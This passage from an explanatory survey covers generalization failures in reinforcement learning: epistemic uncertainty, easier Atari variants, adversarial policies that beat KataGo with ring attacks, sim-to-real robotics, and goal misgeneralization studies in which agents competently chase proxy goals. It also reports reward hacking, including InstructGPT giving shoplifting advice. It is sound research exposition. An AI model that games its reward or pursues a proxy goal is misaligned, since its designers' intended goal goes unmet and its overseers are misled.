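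Suppose the agent can also look through a window and see the cheese, for a penalty of 0.1 points. By looking, it would never lose more than 0.1 points, whatever the color. But on both training levels it scores higher by following the colors, so a perfect learner stops looking.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues make this argument in general form in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021). Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which always gives the answer if the robot can interpret it. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so it relies on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have worked better.

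What the agent saw in training, D, is consistent with many possible environments M. If P(M | D) is the probability of each one given that experience, the return to expect from a policy π in the test is

E[J_M(π)], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in environment M. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the return on the training levels, which is a different quantity. Ghosh and colleagues call the problem of maximizing the average an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an environment in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" refers to a lack of knowledge. The map does show where the otters are, but a robot that can't read it is in the same position as one that has no map.

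They also prove that the policy with the highest expected test return sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. Looking through the window is one such action. An agent that knew which level it was in would do better to go straight to the correct door, so looking is the best choice only for an agent that doesn't know.

To test the argument, Ghosh and colleagues turned image recognition into a game. The agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. The standard agent repeated the same wrong guess. Two modified agents performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

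The mathematics of this game shows why some randomness helps an agent without memory. If label i is correct with probability pᵢ and the agent picks it with probability πᵢ on each try, the average number of guesses is

Σ pᵢ / πᵢ,

which is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. An agent that is 90% sure of one label and gives another the remaining 10% should pick the first label three-quarters of the time. It will then make 0.6 wrong guesses on average. If it always picks its favorite, it never finds the answer in one case out of ten.

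This may partly explain why random behavior helped in CoinRun, but randomness does not always help. The right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that ignore this can do arbitrarily badly. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP got clearly higher test scores than the standard algorithm in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent's test score fell during training until it was worse than that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this.

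The argument explains why the gap exists but not how large it will be in a given game. If the training levels contain enough information to determine the best behavior on new levels, as thousands of CoinRun levels apparently do, the same behavior maximizes both the training return and the expected test return.

### Making the game easier

People score lower when a game gets harder, so an agent that fails on a harder version of its game hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made Atari games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game is running and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation stops all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, and another removes the monkeys that attack the player in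 Kangaroo.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the height of the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the paddle. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer watching one over the other, because their positions agree. When researchers freeze the opponent while the ball is moving toward the agent, the game gets easier for a person, but agents that relied on the paddle do worse. The paddle has the same role as the wall color in the two-door game.

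To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The agents had trained for the standard 200 million frames. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents lost more.

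This contrast looks sharper than it would in a random sample of variations because the researchers picked ones on which most agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to do well. The people also played the variation last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. In a wider set than these 15 cases, covering about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent still scored significantly lower than on the originals, although IMPALA's average stayed above the level of an expert human.

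Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, instead of the picture. Changing an object's color hardly affected them. The best of these agents, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games, but most changes to the rules still caused large losses. The list identifies the objects but not which ones matter. People know before they play that a parked car can't run anyone over, but the Freeway agent had never seen one.

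### Beating superhuman Go programs

The Atari agents trained on only one version of their game. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves seem better protected, because they train on millions of different positions against a capable opponent that exploits their mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

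"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained from random weights to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could see which moves KataGo's network would choose in any position, but not the network's weights. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, the attacker still won 72%.

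The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo fails to recognize the danger until it is too late to escape. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Any decent player could have defended against the attack, but KataGo had trained against copies of itself, which had no reason to steer the game into such positions.

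*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three ways to fix this. KataGo's developer had already started some of the program's practice games from hand-written examples of the ring position. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing spent on the defended program, it won 92% of games with only slightly different tactics. Searching further ahead gave only partial protection. KataGo's strongest network from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to such an attacker while examining 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, using a tactic that doesn't involve rings, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

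The researchers also ran an arms race, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, losing only a few percent of those games. The ninth attacker then won 90% of its games against the final defender. A new attacker trained outside the arms race won 81%, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. This program also lost to ring attacks. They think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause.

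To a person, the rings in these attacks all look like the same trick, and someone who learns to avoid one can avoid the others. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had practiced on but remained weak against others. Such failures are rare in ordinary games, where KataGo is far stronger than any human. Still, Wang and colleagues' result shows that a program's very high average score, even against strong opponents, is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

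### From simulation to real robots

A robot that learns by trial and error would take years to gather enough experience and would break many times. Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator and copy it to the robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, so the conditions the policy meets on the real robot are always out of distribution to some degree.

*Domain randomization* is the most common way to handle differences between simulation and the physical world. Suppose engineers want a robot hand to turn a cube, but they don't know exactly how slippery or heavy the cube is or how quickly the motors respond. They choose a range for each quantity, wide enough that it should include the true value, and the simulator draws a new value from each range at the start of every episode. The policy usually doesn't receive these values, so it can earn a high average reward only by acting in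 a way that works across the draws. The engineers then run the trained policy on the real robot, where conditions should resemble those in training if the ranges were well chosen.

A policy with memory can do better than a single compromise for all the draws. If the cube slides further than usual in the first few seconds, the policy can adjust its grip for the rest of the episode. The agent with two doors should have done the same, using the start of the episode to work out what kind of level it was in.

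The ranges are difficult to choose because narrow ones may exclude the real-world values and wide ones may make the task too hard to learn. In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube. Training began in a simulator with one fixed value for each quantity. The algorithm widened a range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy did badly there. Training covered about 13,000 simulated years. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers.

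On the real hand, the best policy completed 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% when it needed 26, the most that any scramble requires. This policy was trained with wider ranges than the engineers had set by hand, which raised the average number of successful moves in a row from about two to about 27.

Walking robots have transferred more reliably, partly because engineers put a lot of effort into the reward. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on a real robot. The reward was a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one pays the robot for matching a commanded velocity v*:

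exp(−|v − v*|² / 0.25),

which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 if the robot is off by half a meter per second. Other terms penalize bouncing, rocking, collisions, high motor forces and sudden changes in the commands to the motors, and one rewards longer steps.

A robot rewarded only for speed might learn to shuffle or vibrate its legs in ways that work in the simulator but that real motors can't reproduce. The penalties steer training away from such movements, so they improve transfer to the real robot as well as the gait. Like OpenAI Five's detailed rewards, they also give the agent some of its designers' knowledge.

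Some of these skills carried over to conditions missing from the simulator. Joonho Lee and colleagues reported in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) that a robot without cameras, trained only on rigid simulated ground, walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. By training on varied terrain, the robot had learned to react to slipping and stumbling in general, and many kinds of real ground cause both.

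Later robots combined varied simulation with measurements of the real machine. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone with a policy trained in simulation. They used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors, and Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A change in lighting could make it fail, because its vision system relied on the track looking as it had during data collection. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network was also trained by reinforcement learning and sent commands directly to the motors.

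*ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to humanoid robots. It first trains a policy in simulation and runs it on the real robot. It then trains a second network to compensate for the difference between the simulated and real movements, and continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. This is not strictly a zero-shot test, because the training uses data from the conditions in which the policy will be used.

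The robots did better than the Atari agents largely because their designers knew what would change. Engineers can list friction, weight, motor delay and the shape of the ground, and vary them. But they can't vary what they haven't thought of, and a list of physical quantities doesn't cover unfamiliar objects or people who behave unexpectedly.

### Can knowledge of the physics replace variety?

Sometimes an engineer can't build many different training environments but does know the equations that describe them. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use the equations to turn experience from one setting into approximate experience for nearby ones. Let c₀ be the training value of some quantity, such as a weight or a friction coefficient, and let s′ be the situation that followed an action. The same action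 at a different value c would have led to approximately

s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · (c − c₀),

and a similar formula corrects the reward. The algorithm adds these invented steps to the training data.

The formula is accurate for small changes in a cart's mass but not for large ones. If a constant force raises the speed of a 1-kilogram cart by 0.1 meters per second, it raises the speed of a 1.1-kilogram cart by 0.0909, and the formula gives 0.09. For a 2-kilogram cart, the true value is 0.05 and the formula gives zero. Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and smooth enough equations, the error in the estimated returns grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. In their simulations, the method generalized about as well as domain randomization, although the agent had trained in a single setting. But the method needs equations that change smoothly and an agent that knows the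 value of c, and neither condition holds for a new maze or a game with different rules.

Another option is to learn the simulator from data. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recordings from seven Procgen games, made by players ranging from random to expert. The agents then practiced only inside that model, returning more often to starting points where they had done better than they expected, on the theory that they had the most left to learn there. On levels that neither the model nor the agents had seen, these agents did significantly better than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Güzel and colleagues hope that much larger world models, trained on internet video, could supply varied environments for agents of all kinds. Even if such agents started from random weights, they would be learning in a world built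 from human recordings.

In his Cambridge thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) points out that learned simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong outside the data they learned from. He concludes that some mismatch between the training environment and the real world is inevitable. Chapman and colleagues similarly conclude that generalizing from a few training settings is impossible without enough structure and prior information. An agent trained from scratch gets that information only from the variety in its environments and from its designers. As of 2026, its designers still have to decide in advance which changes it should handle, and the Go results show how easily they can miss one.

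## When the skill carries over, does the goal carry over too?

The high scores on new CoinRun levels did not show whether the agent was seeking the coin or the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to distinguish between the two goals.

The agents trained on the ordinary game, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The trained agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it usually ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

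*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward. The goal it appears to pursue is called a *proxy goal*. Pursuing it earned the same reward as pursuing the intended goal during training, but the two goals differ elsewhere. In CoinRun, for example, running to the right always led to the coin until the researchers moved it.

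### Lost skill, wrong goal or wrong reward

An agent can also fail in new conditions because it loses its skill. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun images, the agent could no longer play competently, so there was little point in asking what goal it was pursuing.

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, comes from a fault in the reward. The simulated cyclist that rode in small circles earned its bonus under the rule its designers wrote, but the rule was badly written. The reward in CoinRun did not have this fault, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin.

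| Failure | What the agent does | Score on the reward as written | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Gets stuck or moves aimlessly | Low | CoinRun with altered contrast |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues something else | Low | CoinRun with the coin moved |
| Reward hacking | Competently collects a badly chosen reward | High | The circling cyclist |

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reward hacking, in which the feedback is wrong, from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is right but fits more than one goal. Both can produce the same behavior. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always there, it would have run past a moved coin in the same way, and the fault would have been in the reward. A better reward fixes reward hacking, but no redefinition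 of the CoinRun reward would have given the agent more information, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

### The coin, the cheese, the gem and the keys

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place on some share of the training levels. Doing this on 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) was enough to make the agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

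They also tested whether the original agent responded to the coin at all. An agent that only runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so they estimated how often it would collect a coin it could not see. The original agent missed the coin less often than this estimate predicts, so it responded to the coin at least a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found almost the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that their agent ignored it. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and they measured average reward instead of how often the agent passed the coin. Either difference could explain the disagreement. In both experiments the coin had little influence, and a little variety in its position during training corrected this. Shah and colleagues' agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after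 training with coins only in its rightmost fifth.

The maze agent, trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, behaved in much the same way. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in a random place, the agent still found its way through the new mazes, but it went to the top-right corner instead of to the cheese.

Another version of the maze removed location as a cue. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape of its training target. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in training determined which feature it should follow, so the preference came from the network and the learning algorithm. The agent misgeneralized if the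 designer meant it to collect lines, but not if the designer meant it to collect yellow things.

The proxies in these games matched the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues also built a game, Keys and Chests, in which the proxy was only a means to the reward. An agent in a maze picks up keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns a reward for every chest it opens. With K keys collected and C chests in the maze, it can open at most

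min(K, C)

chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key was worth one more chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were worthless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that show how many it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode on this.

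Hoarding keys delays the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so a 100-step detour before the last chest cuts that chest's discounted value by about 10%. Going straight to the chest would therefore have earned a higher discounted return, but the agent had learned to collect keys in mazes where collecting them was nearly always the right choice.

### Two proxies in one agent

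One part of the network, the *actor*, chooses the moves, and another, the *critic*, estimates the return. In these agents, both parts share the layers that process the picture, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so one might expect them to end up with the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 CoinRun images taken from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, where a wall stands, than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

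Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran on through it in every one, while the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". In training, the episode always ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no experience that distinguished these three goals. They conclude that the actor learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". An actor could therefore still learn the wrong goal from a critic that had the right one.

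### A formal test for goal-seeking

Applying the definition requires a way to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues took their method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming them helps us predict what it does. For example, assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict its path, since we would still have to explain why it wants to travel along a parabola.

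The observer records a path τ, the sequence of situations and moves, and computes how probable that path is under two kinds of explanation. One is a mixture of goal-seeking agents, one for each possible goal R. The other is a mixture of *devices*, each a fixed rule d that reacts to what is immediately in front of it. With η as the weight that the observer gives each candidate beforehand,

p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R)

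p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d).

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over the paths it takes there. If an observer starts by thinking that a goal-seeker and a device are equally likely to have produced a path, the probability that a goal-seeker produced it is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

A maze of 13 open squares shows how this works. Dots are open squares and hash marks are walls:

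```
# # . # .
# # . # .
# # . . .
# # . # #
. . . . .
```

The agent starts in the bottom-left square. During training, it always found the cheese in the top-right square. In the test, the cheese is in the bottom-right square, four steps straight ahead, but the agent goes right twice, up twice, right twice and up twice, and ends in the top-right square without reaching the cheese.

Take the goal-seeking explanation. Each of the 13 squares could be the goal, so each gets a weight of 1/13. Orseau and colleagues assume that a goal-seeker takes the best step with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and they average over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. If the goal is the top-right square, all eight steps were the single best step, and the average is

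∫ (1 − ε)⁸ dε = 1/9.

The goal-seeking mixture therefore gives the path a probability of at least 1/13 × 1/9 = 1/117. The other possible goals add a little more.

A device's moves depend only on the direction of its last move and whether the next square in that direction is open. For each such situation, it has fixed but unknown probabilities of moving up, down, left and right, and the observer averages over all possible values of these probabilities. If a situation occurs n times and the device makes the four moves a, b, c and d times, the average probability of those moves is 3! a! b! c! d! / (n + 3)!. If we assume the agent started facing right, it faced right with an open square ahead four times, and went right three times and up once, which gives 1/140. It faced up with an open square ahead three times, and went up twice and right once, which gives 1/60. It faced right with a wall ahead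 once, and went up, which gives 1/4. The product is 1/33,600.

The path is about 287 times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation than under the device explanation, so the probability that the agent is a goal-seeker is above 99%. The device explanation fits poorly because the agent reacted differently to the same surroundings, turning at one junction and going straight elsewhere, in a way that makes sense only if it was heading for a particular place. Since the agent earned no cheese, the path counts as goal misgeneralization.

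Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The scores in the table are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | Score as goal-seeker | Score as device | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal at its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
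| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test gave the expected result each time. But a script produced all these paths to imitate the different kinds of policy, so the experiment shows only that the definition can tell the kinds apart. Langosco and colleagues did not run the test on the trained CoinRun agent. They say that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

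### Shields, trees and bad guides

Shah and colleagues define the failure without a probability calculation. The agent must still be able to pursue the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little further training would be enough to make it do so. Its behavior must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. This definition applies to any learning system, including language models.

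Shah and colleagues trained agents to play a game on a 14-by-14 grid containing five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each attack. If a monster catches an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps and tested on episodes of 200. There are nearly always monsters around in the first 25 steps, so gathering shields is useful. Later in the test episodes, the agent had often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced periods without monsters during training, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

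More practice of the same kind would probably not have helped, since each agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped changing. The feedback wasn't misleading either, since the agent had earned points for apples and never for shields. But it had never been in a situation where always collecting shields earned it many fewer points than collecting them only while there were monsters. It collected more shields than it needed, but it still collected some apples.

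The agent caused the change in conditions itself by destroying the monsters. Shah and colleagues show the same thing in a game about chopping down trees, in which the agent learns without interruption and the environment never resets. The grid holds up to ten trees, and each one the agent fells earns a point. The chance that a new tree appears at a given step depends on the number n still standing:

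0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million. With nine trees standing, the chance is about 29%. With one it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always paid off. Once it was good at chopping, it felled every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to hold back when trees were scarce. When the researchers set the minimum to zero, the trees never came back.

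Shah and colleagues took their next example from an earlier DeepMind project rather than designing it to fail. The project had trained an agent, without human data, to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent earned points for the right order and lost points for the wrong one. In training, a partner program often showed the way, and the agent learned to follow its partner and remember the route. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost point after point, although it received each reward as part of its input and could in principle have noticed the losses. An agent moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck, a much milder failure than competently following the wrong partner.

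Language models can fail in this way without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-weight model Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. They also discuss InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had learned to be informative because it had seen few harmful questions in training. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred such advice, the feedback was wrong and this was reward hacking. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

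Researchers deliberately produced most of these failures, and Shah and colleagues say their examples therefore give little information about how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Is "move right" a goal?

One can object that "goal" is too strong a word for a habit, and that the CoinRun agent perhaps has no more of a goal than a wind-up toy that rolls forward. Its behavior at the permeable wall supports this objection, because an agent that wanted to reach the end of the level would have stopped there.

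The formal test doesn't rule it out either. Its result for a straight run depends on which goals the observer considered possible beforehand. Suppose an agent crosses the bottom row of an empty 20-by-20 room, moving right 19 times. If any of the 400 squares could be its goal, the goal-seeking mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/400 × 1/20, or 1/8,000. A device needs only one rule to produce the path, and the formula above gives it a probability of 1/1,540, so the device explanation is favored by about five to one. But if the observer considers only four possible goals, one of which is the end of that row, the probability under goal-seeking rises to 1/80, and goal-seeking is favored by about 19 to one.

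Orseau and colleagues simulate an object that moves along the walls of a room. It seems to be trying to avoid the walls, but a simple rule for turning when there is a wall ahead explains its path far better than any goal in their list. They also discuss two less clear-cut cases from Dennett. A thermostat is borderline because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network reacts to each position without looking ahead, so it is in a sense all habit. But describing it as a mechanism would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

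This suggests the best reply to the objection. An agent has a goal, in this sense, if the goal predicts what it will do in situations where a short list of habits does not. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues likewise say their experiments do not show that the network contains its own search process aimed at some objective.

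By this standard, the case for goals is stronger for the maze agents than for the CoinRun agent. Each new maze requires different turns to reach the top-right corner, and an agent that always moved up and right would soon be stuck in a dead end. The agent trained on yellow lines finds its way to a gem that may be anywhere. The key collector delays reaching the last chest to fetch keys it cannot use, which a preferred direction of movement doesn't explain. The CoinRun agent is closer to the thermostat, but "move right" still leaves out much of what it does, since it must time its jumps over obstacles and around enemies in levels it hasn't seen.

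Another way to tell goals from stored responses is to see whether a system copes with new circumstances. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe programs, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up its moves in a stored table. The two can play identically on an ordinary board. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly argues that a goal-directed policy would need to adapt to new circumstances and would probably choose actions by their consequences. The CoinRun and maze agents adapt to new layouts, but the experiments don't show whether they do so by working out the consequences of their actions.

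Others treat goal-seeking as a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it pursues a given goal, at some level of competence, than if we assume that it chooses at random. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

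0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19,

and if it always does, the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Suppose the mouse trained with the cheese always on the right, and now always turns right. In training it scores 0.69 for both the goal "reach the cheese" and the goal "reach the right-hand side". When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the first score falls to 0 and the second stays at 0.69, which indicates goal misgeneralization. But the measure compares the mouse only with random behavior, so a mere habit of turning right also gets the top score. An observer can use the measure to tell *which* goal fits, but needs the comparison with devices to judge whether there is a goal at all.

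For anyone relying on the agent, this dispute matters less than it may seem, because both descriptions predict that the CoinRun agent will run past the coin. Their predictions differ when something blocks its usual route, and in that case the more flexible agent is harder to stop.

### Necessary conditions, but not sufficient ones

Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralization has two requirements. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new conditions, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in those new conditions. Both requirements are easy to meet, since almost every real task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about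 food and love.

An agent can meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. Some CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels. Moving right still led to the coin in at least 98% of their training levels and no longer reliably did so in the test, yet these agents mostly went for the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. For example, agents pick up keys more often than they open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that the training objective can matter too.

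Agents can keep using a proxy even when it is imperfect. In a further maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a block at the top-right corner, using a larger block for each successive agent, so the corner was no longer an exact guide to the cheese. Agents trained with larger blocks did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the block was quite large. A few exceptions were enough to correct the CoinRun agents, while the maze agents needed training with the cheese spread over a wide area.

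## What decides which goal an agent learns, and can it be predicted?

The reward didn't determine whether the maze agent trained on yellow lines would later go to a yellow gem or a red line. That might have depended on the network's design, how the game draws its objects, the order of the training tasks or chance. Researchers can tell these apart by training many agents and changing one thing at a time.

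### The same training a thousand times over

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. The original game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, and they found that this erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20%. The original agent may therefore have gone to the gem partly because it often couldn't see the red line. Their mazes are five squares wide, so both shapes stay visible, and training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

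In the first experiment, 100 agents each trained for 10 million steps on mazes with a yellow line. They differed only in the *random seed*, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, here the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then put each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes, each with two objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Trained agents took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference for it.

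Most of the 100 agents went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, as in the original experiment, though several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line while others still went to the gem, and most of them kept their skill. The agents differed only in their random seed, yet they behaved as if they had different goals.

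The explanation is that the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line has high numbers in the red and green grids and zeros in the blue one, so an agent can find it using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a pure red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer yellow. An agent that relies on the red grid misses a green line in the same way.

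To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line over the red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

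Another result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background should all have learned the same thing, because the line appears in only one grid. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. The researchers say they don't know why. Both objects appear in the red grid, so the choice must have depended on something else, such as the shape or the green in the yellow line.

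Some outcomes were rare. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single primary color. The researchers searched the data for unusual agents, so they were likely to find some. With a single case in 512, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 100. Still, a developer who trained 20 agents would have a 96% chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 512.

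Testing one trained agent therefore shows how that agent behaves, but other agents from the same training procedure may behave differently. This limitation applies to every single-agent result about a learned goal, including the original yellow-gem result.

### Twelve objects and two stages

Although luck plays a part, training may still determine most of what an agent goes for, which would make its goal at least partly predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests how much of an agent's goal follows from its training history. The mazes are eight squares wide and contain an object that is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

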